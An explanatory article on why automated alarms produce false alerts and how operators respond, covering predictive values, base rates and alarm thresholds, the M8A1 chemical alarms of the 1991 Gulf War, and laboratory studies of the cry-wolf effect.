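# False alarms in automated alerts and how operators respond to alarms and to silence

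## What an alert's error rates mean for the person who hears it

An automated alert is a signal from a machine that a threat, target or fault is present. Alerts come from smoke detectors, collision warning systems in cars and cockpits, software that monitors computer networks for intruders, and the radars and satellites that armed forces use to look for incoming missiles. Usually a person, the operator, hears the alert and has to decide how to respond. Researchers use "alert" and "alarm" to mean the same thing.

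An alert system can sound when nothing is there (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). After many false alarms, people tend to respond to alerts slowly or not at all, even when the alerts are true. Human factors researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Misses teach operators that silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, so they go back to watching the raw data and neglect other work. The severity of both problems depends a good deal on error rates, and the rates that matter to the operator differ from the ones engineers use to describe the machine.

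### Four outcomes and a threshold

An alert system that judges events one at a time either sounds or stays silent for each one. If the event is real, sounding is a hit and staying silent is a miss. If the event is harmless, sounding is a false alarm and staying silent is a correct silence.

Engineers describe an alert system with two rates. The hit rate is the share of real events that set off an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do. A false alarm rate of 1% means that one harmless event in a hundred triggers an alert, but people often misread it as meaning that one alert in a hundred is false.

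An alert system usually reduces the evidence to a single score and sounds when the score passes a threshold. Real events tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, define sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the average score of real events and the average score of harmless ones, in standard deviations. A better sensor raises d′. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′, but it trades false alarms for missed events or the reverse.

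Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested a cockpit traffic warning with student pilots at two alert thresholds. Out of every 80 aircraft, 46 were on a conflicting course and 34 were harmless. At the higher threshold, the warning caught 36 of the conflicts and sounded for 10 of the harmless aircraft. At the lower one, it caught 42 and sounded for 16. The lower threshold therefore produced six fewer misses and six more false alarms, but the warning was correct for 60 of the 80 aircraft at either setting. Both versions were 75% reliable, though a pilot would find them rather different to use.

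### Why an accurate system can be wrong most times it sounds

The operator knows only whether the alert has sounded, so the useful questions are how likely a threat is when it sounds and how likely safety is when it doesn't. The first probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. The second is the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are correct. Both depend on the system's hit rate *h*, its false alarm rate *f* and the base rate *p*, which is how often the real event occurs among all the events the system judges. The base rate does not depend on the system itself.

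$$\text{PPV} = \frac{h\,p}{h\,p + f\,(1-p)} \qquad\qquad \text{NPV} = \frac{(1-f)(1-p)}{(1-f)(1-p) + (1-h)\,p}$$

Suppose a radar follows 10,000 tracks (a track is one object followed over time), of which 10 are hostile. The hit rate is 99% and the false alarm rate is 1%. The system alerts on about 10 hostile tracks and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about 10 of its 110 alerts are true. The PPV is therefore 9%, although the system judges 99% of all tracks correctly. The PPV is low because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1, so 1% of the harmless tracks is about ten times as many as 99% of the hostile ones.

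When the same radar stays silent, it is almost always right. It misses an average of 0.1 hostile tracks in about 9,890 silences, so roughly one silence in 99,000 is wrong.

Here is the same machine, with nothing changed except how many of the 10,000 tracks are hostile:

| Hostile tracks in 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | PPV | Silences that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
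| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% | 1 in 890 |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% | 1 in 9,800 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 1 in 990,000 |

The rarer the threat, the less likely an alert is to be right and the more likely silence is to be right. Odds make this quick to calculate. An alert multiplies the odds of a threat by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 99 here, so starting odds of 1 to 999 become 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10.

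Test results can mislead because an alert's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, depends on how common targets are. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019), a paper on showing radar operators the PPV when they choose a threshold, gives the example of a radar with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 35%. If a target is present half the time, as the paper assumes, the PPV is about 70%. If only one return in a thousand is a target, the same radar's PPV is about 0.2%.

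Car makers face the same difficulty. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed out that even a collision warning with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming, because collisions are so rare. Computer security has a more extreme case. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of tools for sorting security alerts, cites one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. That figure is the PPV of the detectors that raised the alerts and the base rate for the analyst or program that sorts them afterwards. A sorter as good as the radar above would fall in the bottom row of the table, and about 99 in 100 of the alerts it passed on would still be false.

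### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, named two ways an operator can depend on an alert system. Compliance is acting as an alert directs when it sounds, and reliance is taking no precaution, and not checking, while the alert is silent. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer gave students a simulated production task with a warning light of varying quality, and the results pointed to compliance and reliance as separate dimensions of trust. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) used the distinction to analyze how people ought to respond to warnings.

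When an alert sounds, the operator needs to know how often alerts like it are true, which is the PPV. The NPV describes silences, so it matters when the system is silent, and the PPV has no bearing then. A rational operator's compliance should therefore depend on PPV and not on NPV, and reliance on NPV and not on PPV, as Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) put it in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*.

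Doubling the radar's false alarm rate from 1% to 2% lowers the PPV from 9% to under 5% but barely changes the share of silences that are wrong. If the false alarm rate stays at 1% and the hit rate falls from 99% to 90%, the PPV drops only from 9.0% to 8.3%, which no operator would notice, but wrong silences become ten times as common. False alarms should therefore weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance.

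All this assumes that the operator has some idea of the PPV and NPV, which is fairly reasonable. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) note in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that operators can get a rough sense of both from experience, whereas their daily work doesn't show them the hit rate or the false alarm rate. But people may not keep the two responses as separate as the argument requires, since several experiments have found that false alarms erode reliance too.

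### When a response pays

Knowing that an alert has a 9% chance of being true does not settle what to do about it. That depends on the stakes. Let B be what responding to a real threat saves, compared with not responding. Let C be what responding to a false alarm costs. A response to an alert gains B with probability PPV and loses C the rest of the time, so it pays on average when

$$\text{PPV} \times B > (1 - \text{PPV}) \times C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \text{PPV} > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

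Researchers on medical decision-making have the same rule for when a doctor should treat a patient who may have a disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the same fraction as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy person. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that doctors have not used the rule widely because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

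For the radar with a PPV of 9%, the rule requires B to be more than about ten times C, because about ten false alerts arrive with every true one. Putting on a gas mask easily meets this test, since C is some minutes of discomfort and B may be a life saved. Firing is much harder to justify, because shooting at a friendly aircraft can kill its crew. If that loss is as bad as the one that firing at a real enemy would prevent, B equals C and the PPV has to exceed 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the PPV has to exceed 90%.

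B and C are judgements, too, so two sensible operators who weigh them differently may treat the same alert in opposite ways and neither be wrong. But Manzey and colleagues point out that if nothing distinguishes one alert from the next, the calculation comes out the same for every alert, so a strictly rational operator responds to all of them or to none.

Often, though, the operator can also check other evidence before acting. If a check costs K and always gives the right answer in time, it beats responding blindly when K is less than (1 − PPV) × C, and beats ignoring the alert when K is less than PPV × B. For the 9% alert with B only five times C, responding every time does more harm than good on average, and ignoring every alert misses the real threats. A check that costs a fifth of C is better than both, so an alert that is wrong ten times out of eleven can still be worth having if someone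 can check it.

Most checks are less conclusive than that. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the general version, in which operators have imperfect evidence of their own and should demand more or less of it depending on what the alert has done. After an alert, the operator should act if that evidence favours a threat by a factor of more than

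$$\frac{C}{B} \times \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}.$$

When the operator has no evidence either way, the factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the simple rule above. If B is twice C, the operator of the 9% radar should act on evidence that is at least about five times as likely to come from a hostile track as from a harmless one. During a silence, the same operator should require evidence that is nearly 50,000 times as likely, which in practice means not acting. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator's evidence and the machine's are independent, given whether the track is hostile or harmless. An operator who checks by looking at the same radar return that set off the alert therefore gains much less from the check.

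### Why designers set thresholds low

Designers mostly set alert thresholds low, although raising them would reduce false alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, describe this as a fail-safe approach in which designers try to keep misses to a minimum, so most aids produce mainly false alarms. The reasoning, as Wickens and Colcombe report it, is that a miss usually has worse consequences than a false alarm.

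The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Meyer and Kuchar give the standard formula for the best threshold, which is to sound when the evidence favours a threat by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

A rare threat pushes the threshold up and an expensive miss pushes it down. For the radar, with 999 harmless tracks to each hostile one, the two pressures cancel when a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm. The setting with 99% hits and 1% false alarms is then the best available, if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. On the same assumption (d′ works out at about 4.65), other thresholds would give these results over the 10,000 tracks:

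| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hostile tracks missed | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.1% | 0.1% | 0.59 | 10 | 48% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.10 | 100 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 5.9% | 0.01 | 590 | 1.7% |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom row prevents 0.09 misses and adds about 490 false alarms. A designer should make this change only if a miss is more than 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which many designers would say is true of a missile warning.

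Lowering the threshold helps only if the operator still responds to alerts. Meyer and Kuchar's analysis assumes that the operator and the whole system face the same payoffs, but they may not. Suppose every false alarm stops the operator's work, and the benefit to the operator of responding to a real threat (B) is 20 times the loss from a false alarm (C). At a PPV of 9%, responding is worthwhile if B is more than about 10 times C, so this operator should respond. If the designer lowers the threshold to catch one more hostile track in a hundred and the PPV falls to 1.7%, B must be at least about 59 times C, so the operator should ignore every alert, including those for real threats.

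When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold on their cockpit warning, the student pilots complied with it less, but they did better on their main task and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alarms were justified. However, more than half of the aircraft in their simulation were on a conflicting course, so 72% of the alerts were true even at the lower threshold.

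## Chemical alarms in the 1991 Gulf War

American troops in the 1991 Gulf War also had an alarm with a low threshold, but unlike Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots, they faced almost no real threats for it to detect, and possibly none. The alarm, the M8A1, sampled the air for vapour from nerve agents such as sarin. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, so commanders took the threat seriously, and the Department of Defense counts over 12,000 M8A1s in the war zone. The Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Report of the Special Investigation Unit on Gulf War Illnesses* (1998) found no direct evidence that Iraq used chemical weapons offensively during the war.

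Much of what is known about the alarm's performance comes from the later argument over why so many veterans fell ill. The department, which stood to benefit if the alarms had been false, published *M8A1 Automatic Chemical Agent Alarm* (1997) as part of its inquiry into those illnesses. But the Senate investigators, who sharply criticized the department, reached much the same view of the M8A1.

### What set the alarm off

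According to the Department of Defense's *How the M43A1 Detector Unit works*, a pump drew air past a radioactive source, which broke molecules into ions (charged fragments). A baffle filtered out the light, unstable ions that ordinary air produces. The heavier ions that nerve agent produces got through to a collector and created a current. The horn sounded when the current changed by the amount that a critical concentration of nerve agent would cause.

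The M8A1 measured heavy ions, which many harmless substances produce. *New DOD report explains M8A1 chemical alarms used in Gulf War* (1997), a release from the department's Gulf War news service, GulfLINK, lists diesel and petrol exhaust, burning oil, insecticides, paint fumes, cigarette smoke, floor wax and after-shave.

Engineers had set the alarm to sound at 0.1 to 0.2 milligrams of sarin or a related agent per cubic metre of air, to give unmasked troops as much warning as possible. According to the Department of Defense, this setting increased sensitivity but reduced selectivity, the ability to ignore other chemicals. "Sensitivity" here refers to the alarm's threshold, the smallest amount that triggers it, and not to d′. Lowering the threshold to detect fainter traces of sarin also makes the alarm respond to fainter traces of exhaust.

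Oil smoke, blowing sand and heat also made it harder for the detector to distinguish harmless air from poisoned air, which amounts to a lower d′. One Marine battalion reported that smoke left an oily film on the test paddles, which carry a simulated agent for checking the detector, and that the film tripped the alarms. It called the M8A1s "useless in the smoky, dusty desert environment." An army message from September 1990 reported that sand and exhaust had set off some detectors, which operators couldn't reset and had to send away for repair.

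Low batteries could set off the M8A1 alarm even in clean air. According to the Department of Defense, an aviation regiment reported in September 1990, four months before the fighting began, that batteries lasted 30 to 32 hours in the desert instead of the normal 72. A company usually had five M8A1s, so running them continuously would have meant changing about four batteries a day instead of fewer than two. If a battery was not changed in time, the alarm gave the same signal as for sarin. The chemical staff of the 24th Infantry Division later asked for a separate low-battery signal.

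### What an alarm required of the troops

Operators placed the detectors up to 150 metres upwind of the unit, and an alarm followed within two minutes of a detection. A light wind of 2 metres per second covers that distance in 75 seconds, so troops had to protect themselves before they investigated an alarm.

The Senate investigators wrote that training regulations required everyone to wear a mask, protective suit, gloves and overboots whenever a chemical alarm sounded. This was the highest level of protection, MOPP-4 (Mission Oriented Protective Posture). Troops then kept this gear on for the 20 minutes or more it took to test the air with the M256A1, a hand-held kit whose chemicals change colour when a chemical agent is present. The recommended practice was to use two kits.

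Under an Air Force checklist that the Department of Defense (1996) released, the response to an alarm depended on whether there had been an attack. If the alarm sounded during or after an attack, airmen had to mask at once, make sure people nearby did the same, and broadcast a warning of suspected nerve agent three times on every radio net. If it sounded with no attack, they responded according to the alert and protection levels then in force. This in effect allowed for the base rate, since an alarm after a missile strike is far more likely to be true than one that sounds near idling trucks when there has been no attack.

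Protective suits are uncomfortable, and people work less well in them. They were also scarce, and only a quarter of those the military had scheduled for delivery had arrived by the end of March 1991. Units coped partly by waiting until an attack came to put on full protection. Soldiers at one site told the Senate investigators that they had one set each, though the rules called for two.

Whether it was still worth dressing for every alarm depended on how often the alarms were true. If, for illustration, one in 200 was true, a soldier who waited out a 20-minute test after each alarm would spend about 66 hours in the suit for every real exposure. Most people would accept that if the exposure might kill them. At one in 2,000, the soldier would spend about four weeks in the suit, and whether that was worthwhile is much less clear. Soldiers couldn't easily learn from experience how often the alarms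 were true. Even if one alarm in ten were true, 30 alarms in a row would all be false about 4% of the time. A soldier who had sat through 30 false alarms would feel quite sure that the next was false too, but the evidence would be weaker than that feeling suggested.

### How they responded

According to the Department of Defense, the M8A1s sounded so often that some soldiers lost confidence in them "or worse, turned them off." The department also says that the government had accepted the possibility of more false alarms for the sake of warning, and that the desert produced far more than many soldiers expected. Senate investigators also described complacency and said some troops switched the alarms off. The 24th Infantry Division's staff said false alarms from low batteries had made units raise their protection needlessly and "may have desensitized soldiers to a real hazard."

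This evidence is all testimony and after-action comment. Nobody recorded what share of soldiers masked at the first alarm or the twentieth, or how long they took, so there is no Gulf War response rate to compare with those measured in the laboratory at low PPV. Units that have trouble are also more likely to file complaints. The commander of one cavalry squadron told the Department of Defense that he heard only occasionally of an M8A1 false alarm before the ground war and never ordered a higher level of protection.

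The best-documented case of soldiers disregarding an alarm came just after the fighting, on 4 March 1991, when army engineers blew up 37 bunkers at Khamisiyah, a large Iraqi weapons depot, and one M8A1 sounded. Many units put on full protection, but Senate investigators found that many troops assumed it was another of the false alarms they had been hearing since the war began and did not put on protective gear. Some soldiers ran tests with detection kits. One test gave a partial positive for blister agent, which the M8A1 cannot detect, and further tests led them to conclude that there was no agent. In 1996 United Nations inspectors found evidence that one of the bunkers had held chemical rockets. It is unknown whether any vapour reached the detector.

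Five days later, engineers from one of the same battalions found stacks of rockets in an open pit nearby. They concluded that the rockets held no chemical agent, partly because their M8A1s stayed silent. The rockets actually contained sarin and cyclosarin, a related nerve agent. An M8A1 samples the surrounding air, so its silence beside sealed rockets was very weak evidence about their contents. When UN inspectors tested a leaking rocket that October, they had to hold a sensitive detector inches away to get a reading. Soldiers at Khamisiyah discounted an alarm and relied on a silence, which fits the prediction that false alarms mainly damage compliance. But this is a single episode, and the engineers had also looked at the rockets' markings and had received no intelligence warnings about the site.

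### How many alarms, and how many true ones

The Senate investigators thought it impossible to determine the total. They suggested that, with over 12,000 systems deployed, there could have been tens of thousands of alarms that were false or sounded only for maintenance. This is a guess based on the number of systems. It may be well short if it is meant to include tests, since testing each system once a week through six weeks of war would alone produce 72,000 alarms.

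Only a few reported detections may have been true alarms, and none is firmly established. A chart in PBS's *Detections of Chemical Weapons*, which draws on US and Czech military documents, includes an American report from 17 January 1991 that an M8A1, an M256 kit and a hand-held monitor all indicated nerve agent. Czech units reported nerve agent on 19 January and mustard agent on 24 January. Allied forces didn't verify the Czech findings, but the Senate investigators judged them credible, at very low levels and with no apparent harm to the Czech soldiers.

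Agreement between the instruments would be stronger evidence if their errors were independent, as Meyer and Kuchar's formula requires. Jon Palfreman, who produced a PBS documentary on the illnesses, lists smoke as a cause of false readings for the M8A1, the M256A1 kit and the hand-held monitor. Pesticides can affect both the M8A1 and the kit. The kit was much more accurate than the M8A1, but when smoke had caused the alarm, a positive kit result was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

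Even the kit's result could be in doubt afterwards. In the Department of Defense's *11th Marines NBC Activity*, a Marine recalled that alarms sounded in the early hours, Marines put on full protective gear, and kits tested positive for nerve agent two or three times. His unit attributed the readings to vehicle exhaust or fumes from an abandoned camp, and removed its masks. A unit log from that night records a gas alert, mentions burning fuel fumes, and then gives an all-clear with a negative kit result.

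The most capable check in the theatre was the Fox, an armoured vehicle carrying a mass spectrometer, which breaks a chemical into ions and identifies it from their pattern. The US had 60. The Department of Defense's *Fox Alerts in the 24th Infantry Division* (2000) describes a two-stage test. In the first stage, the instrument compared four ions from a sample with a list of up to 22 compounds and sounded an alarm if they matched. Many harmless compounds share those ions. To confirm an alert, the operator had to cool the sampling line from 180 to 120 degrees Celsius, clean the probe, hold it within 5 centimetres of the source and compare the new sample with a library of 60 compounds. This took several minutes, and Palfreman reports that many Fox crews were driving with tank convoys and had no time for it.

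One Fox operator kept his printouts, which recorded eight alerts, because he believed they proved that troops had encountered chemical agents. Army experts who examined the first seven alerts in 1993 found that the crew had not followed the confirmation procedure. They "firmly" believed that all were false alarms but couldn't be certain, and they grew more confident in 1998 after seeing further printouts. The department went further and judged that chemical agents were "definitely not" present, because no other detector had corroborated the alerts, unprotected people nearby reported no symptoms, and Iraq didn't possess some of the agents indicated. This evidence is persuasive for one vehicle but doesn't show how many of the other Foxes' alerts were false.

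### Whether every alarm was false

Senators Donald Riegle and Alfonse D'Amato had already put the opposing view in *The Riegle Report* (1994). They wrote that French, Czech and many American commanders had confirmed that alarms were sounding because of fallout from the bombing of Iraqi chemical sites. By their account, troops stopped taking precautions when true alarms sounded because their superiors kept telling them there was no danger.

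The senators also pointed out that the M8A1 needed a concentration 1,000 times higher than the level at which long-term exposure to sarin becomes hazardous. This is a good argument that a silent M8A1 didn't prove the air was safe. But it weakens their claim that drifting fallout set off the alarms, because the fallout would have had to reach that higher concentration at the detector. Troops may well have breathed traces of agent while exhaust and dying batteries set off nearly all the alarms they heard.

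In June 1996, after five years of denying that Iraq had deployed chemical weapons in the war, the Department of Defense announced that some had been at Khamisiyah. The demolition of a pit there on 10 March 1991 potentially exposed more than 100,000 US troops to low levels of nerve agent, according to *The prevalence of mild cognitive impairment in Gulf War veterans*. That figure depends on models of how the plume spread. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, called the modelling flawed in *Gulf War Illnesses* and recommended that no further health studies use it, because it couldn't show who had been exposed. The department disagreed. A plume released in March cannot account for alarms that sounded in January and February.

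Medical researchers have continued to use the alarms as evidence. *The effect of disease misclassification* found that, among 6,497 veterans, having heard nerve agent alarms was strongly associated with Gulf War illness under one definition of the illness (an adjusted odds ratio of 4.12), and about half as strongly under two others. Real exposure would produce such a link, but so might better recall among ill veterans, or time spent near the insecticides and fumes that also trigger the M8A1, if the adjustments didn't fully account for it. The association therefore doesn't establish that the alarms detected nerve agent.

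### The replacement

The department planned to start replacing the M8A1 in March 1998 with the M22 Automatic Chemical Agent Detector Alarm, which can also detect mustard agent, unlike the M8A1. DVIDS's *Mustard Gas Exposure Likely, Report Finds* (1997) reports that one American soldier probably suffered mustard burns after exploring an Iraqi bunker on 1 March 1991. An M8A1 at the entrance would not have sounded.

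The department also expected the M22 to give fewer false alarms, especially in response to petrol and diesel exhaust. That would mean a higher d′, not merely a higher threshold. It made these forecasts before the new alarm reached the troops. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the army planned to issue one M22 to each platoon and one to each company headquarters. For a company of three or four platoons, that is about as many detectors as before, so soldiers would hear fewer false alarms only if each machine produced fewer.

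In fiscal 2023 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported similar difficulty with a newer detector, AVCAD, which needed higher concentrations of agent than its requirement allowed and also exceeded its permitted false alarm rate.

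## Laboratory alarms that are right one time in ten to nine times in ten

There are no response rates for the M8A1 from the Gulf War. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the share of alarms that are true (the PPV) and records every response, and so can see how people's behaviour changes as the PPV falls.

### Waiting for an electric shock

Much of the research on the cry-wolf effect goes back to the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who studied it with threats that frightened people. In 1971 Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for an unavoidable electric shock and measured their fear by heart rate. Half of them also had to do another stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. This group's heart rates indicated less fear of the shock than the other group's.

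*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) collects experiments on how a threat that never materialises affects people's fear and their efforts to protect themselves. In one experiment, three warnings (A, B and C) led up to a shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. They could act at any point, but most of those who acted did so as soon as warning A began. Breznitz suspected that the moment of decision explained how fear and protective behaviour were linked, so the next experiment put people under time pressure. Other experiments varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, or tested whether explaining why the last warning had been false would restore a warning's credibility.

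Breznitz found that false alarms had a strong and reliable effect, but was mainly interested in fear. Later researchers mostly dropped the shock and gave people a second task that competed with the alarms for their time. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings with different PPVs. Most responses were immediate when the PPV was 39% or more, but people were much slower at 25%, the lowest value tested.

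A response is worthwhile when the PPV exceeds C/(B + C), so someone who changes behaviour at a PPV between 25% and 39% is acting as if the benefit of responding promptly to a real danger is about 1.6 to 3 times the loss from responding promptly to a false one. That seems reasonable for many dangers. But slowing down is milder than ignoring the alarm, since people still respond after finishing what they are doing.

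### Probability matching

James Bliss, then a doctoral student at the University of Central Florida, studied whether people responded to alarms at all. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect* (1993), he gave 138 students a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The published version, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton's *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), describes the alarms as green, yellow or red lights, paired with cockpit warning sounds of low, medium or high urgency.

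About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy, which Bliss called extreme responding. According to Manzey and colleagues, this meant answering every alarm when 75% were true and none when 25% were. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates modestly.

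Probability matching loses points. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true, and that a right decision earns two points and a wrong one loses two. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time and averages one point per alarm. Someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 for answering true alarms plus 0.25 × 0.25 for ignoring false ones) and averages half a point.

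More generally, if a share *q* of the alarms is true and a person answers a random share *r* of them, the proportion of right decisions is

$$rq + (1-r)(1-q) = (1-q) + r(2q-1).$$

This is a straight line in *r*, so unless something distinguishes one alarm from another, the best choice is always to answer every alarm if *q* is above one half and none if it is below. Unequal stakes move the switching point from one half to C/(B + C), but the line stays straight, so answering a random share of alarms never beats the better of those two choices. Answering a random share can also be dangerous, because someone who matches their response rate to a PPV of 25% fails to respond to three quarters of the real events that the alarm caught.

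### One alarm system, five levels of PPV

Bliss's lowest PPV was 25%, and many alarms in service have a lower one. Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range, from 10% to 90%, in four experiments with 256 students in Berlin. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which a control system checked containers of the finished product one by one. It showed a green light if it judged a container sound and a red light if it judged it faulty. Participants had five seconds to either click a button to have the container reworked or let it pass. Meanwhile, they had to order chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing in the answer.

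Each correct order earned 1.5 points. A right decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the mistake was reworking a sound container or passing a faulty one. Participants received €7 plus a bonus that depended on their points. In the first experiment, the bonus could be as much as €8.

Manzey and colleagues kept the alarm's hit rate at 80% and its false alarm rate at 40%, and changed the PPV only by changing the base rate, from 5 faulty containers in 100 to 81 in 100. Before the main task, participants judged 100 containers, and a buzzer sounded when they were wrong. They then saw a table of how many hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences the system produced, so they knew much more about their alarm than most operators do.

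In the first experiment, 56 students had nothing to go on except the light. Manzey and colleagues' counts for the second block of 100 containers, when people had settled into a strategy, work out as follows:

| Alarms that were true | Participants | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Answered some and ignored others | Answered at least 90% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
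| 50% | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% or 90% | 21 | 0 | 5 | 16 |

On average, participants answered about 16% of the alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were true. The figures in the study imply group averages of roughly 30% when 30% were true and just under 50% when half were. These averages closely resemble probability matching, but they combine people who ignored nearly every alarm with people who answered quite a lot, and few individuals matched. Those with a mixed strategy mostly answered more alarms than matching would predict: 20% when 10% were true, 66% when half were, and 84% when 70% were. Their average was statistically indistinguishable from matching only when 30% of alarms were true, where a group of five people answered 47%.

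Since the two mistakes carried the same penalty, the 16 people who ignored nearly every alarm at PPVs of 50% or less were maximizing their points, or at least losing nothing. Ignoring alarms also left them more time for orders, and the groups with lower PPVs placed more of them. In a real plant, where a missed fault can be far worse than an unnecessary repair, the same behaviour would be dangerous. Manzey and colleagues accept that the cry-wolf effect can be a rational choice, "albeit not with respect to safety".

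The 16 people with mixed strategies at these PPVs and the three who answered nearly every alarm are harder to explain. Manzey and colleagues suggest that those who mixed were reluctant to just ignore alarms and so compromised.

Participants seem to have acted on their own estimates of the PPV. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration*, a 2010 report on the same 56 people, Wiczorek and Manzey compared each person's response rate with the PPV that person had estimated after practice. The estimates were fairly accurate, although people underestimated the reliability of the 70% and 90% alarms and overestimated that of the 10% alarm. Estimated PPV correlated with response rate at 0.65. Stated trust in the alarm correlated with response rate at only 0.35 and added little once the estimate was taken into account. Trust was lowest at a PPV of 50%, where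 the alarm was hardest to predict, which suggests that people were partly rating its predictability.

### What changed when people could check

The second experiment, with 80 new students, added a way to check whether an alarm was true. Participants could open a menu, select the container and look at a picture of its heat distribution, which was always accurate. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't place orders.

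Checking was the most common response at every PPV from 10% to 70%. Manzey and colleagues had expected people to check most at 50%, where the alarm leaves the most doubt, and to go on ignoring alarms that were nearly always false. But the cry-wolf effect had almost disappeared. In the 10% and 30% groups, only two of 32 people ignored more than half of their alarms in the second block, and nobody ignored 90%. At a PPV of 90%, participants responded directly to most alarms, but only four or five of the 16 did almost no checking.

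People's decisions about alarms were most accurate when the alarms were least reliable. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms when 10% of alarms were true, but on only 87% when 90% were true, because they often acted on the more reliable alarms without checking.

Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour at low PPVs "over-checking", and a rough calculation supports them, at least at the bottom of the range. With a PPV of 10%, a block of 100 containers produced about 42 alarms, of which about four were true. Checking every alarm instead of ignoring them all turned about four two-point losses into two-point gains, a difference of 16 points. But in the three groups with PPVs of 50% or less, participants placed about 14 fewer orders per block than they did without the checking option, which lost them 21 points. At a PPV of 50%, checking was clearly worthwhile. A block produced about 53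 alarms, on which participants could at best break even without checking, and checking them all earned about 106 points.

People who over-checked may have thought that missing a fault was worse than its penalty in points. Most participants accepted a 10% risk of reworking a sound container when they complied with an alarm that was right 90% of the time, but hardly anyone accepted a 10% risk of passing a faulty container by ignoring an alarm that was right 10% of the time, although the penalty was the same. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made misses seem worse, or that people may find it easier to forgive themselves for a mistake made by following an alarm than for one made by ignoring it.

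An experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer favours the first explanation. Their 72 participants looked for a digit in a blurry image with help from an automated aid, and could give up two points to look again. Half were told they were screening for cancer and half that they were sorting two types of tissue, but the scoring was the same. With an aid that mostly made false alarms, people looked again more often when they thought they were screening for cancer. With the other two aids the story made little difference, which Wiczorek and Meyer could not fully explain. The cancer version also used red and green signals and the word "target", while the tissue version used two shades of blue, so the story was not the only difference between them.

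### Harder checks and busier people

In the third experiment, checking took about 14 seconds because participants had to inspect two measurements instead of one. They checked slightly less than in the second experiment, but the pattern across PPVs hardly changed. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

Giving participants more work had a bigger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had the original eight-second check and a third task, replacing the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Each full replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. At a PPV of 10%, participants now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90% of them. At 70%, participants mostly complied without checking. At 30% and 50%, checking was still the most common response.

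Busy participants also relied more on the green light. When 7% of green lights were wrong, participants checked about 40% of them in the second experiment but only about 9% in the fourth. Manzey and colleagues point out that the extra work made decisions more rational in some ways, since people stopped spending time on checks that were rarely useful. But the extra work also brought back the cry-wolf effect. People may therefore ignore an alarm on a busy day that they would handle well on a quiet one, even though its PPV is the same.

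### Trying to restore the response

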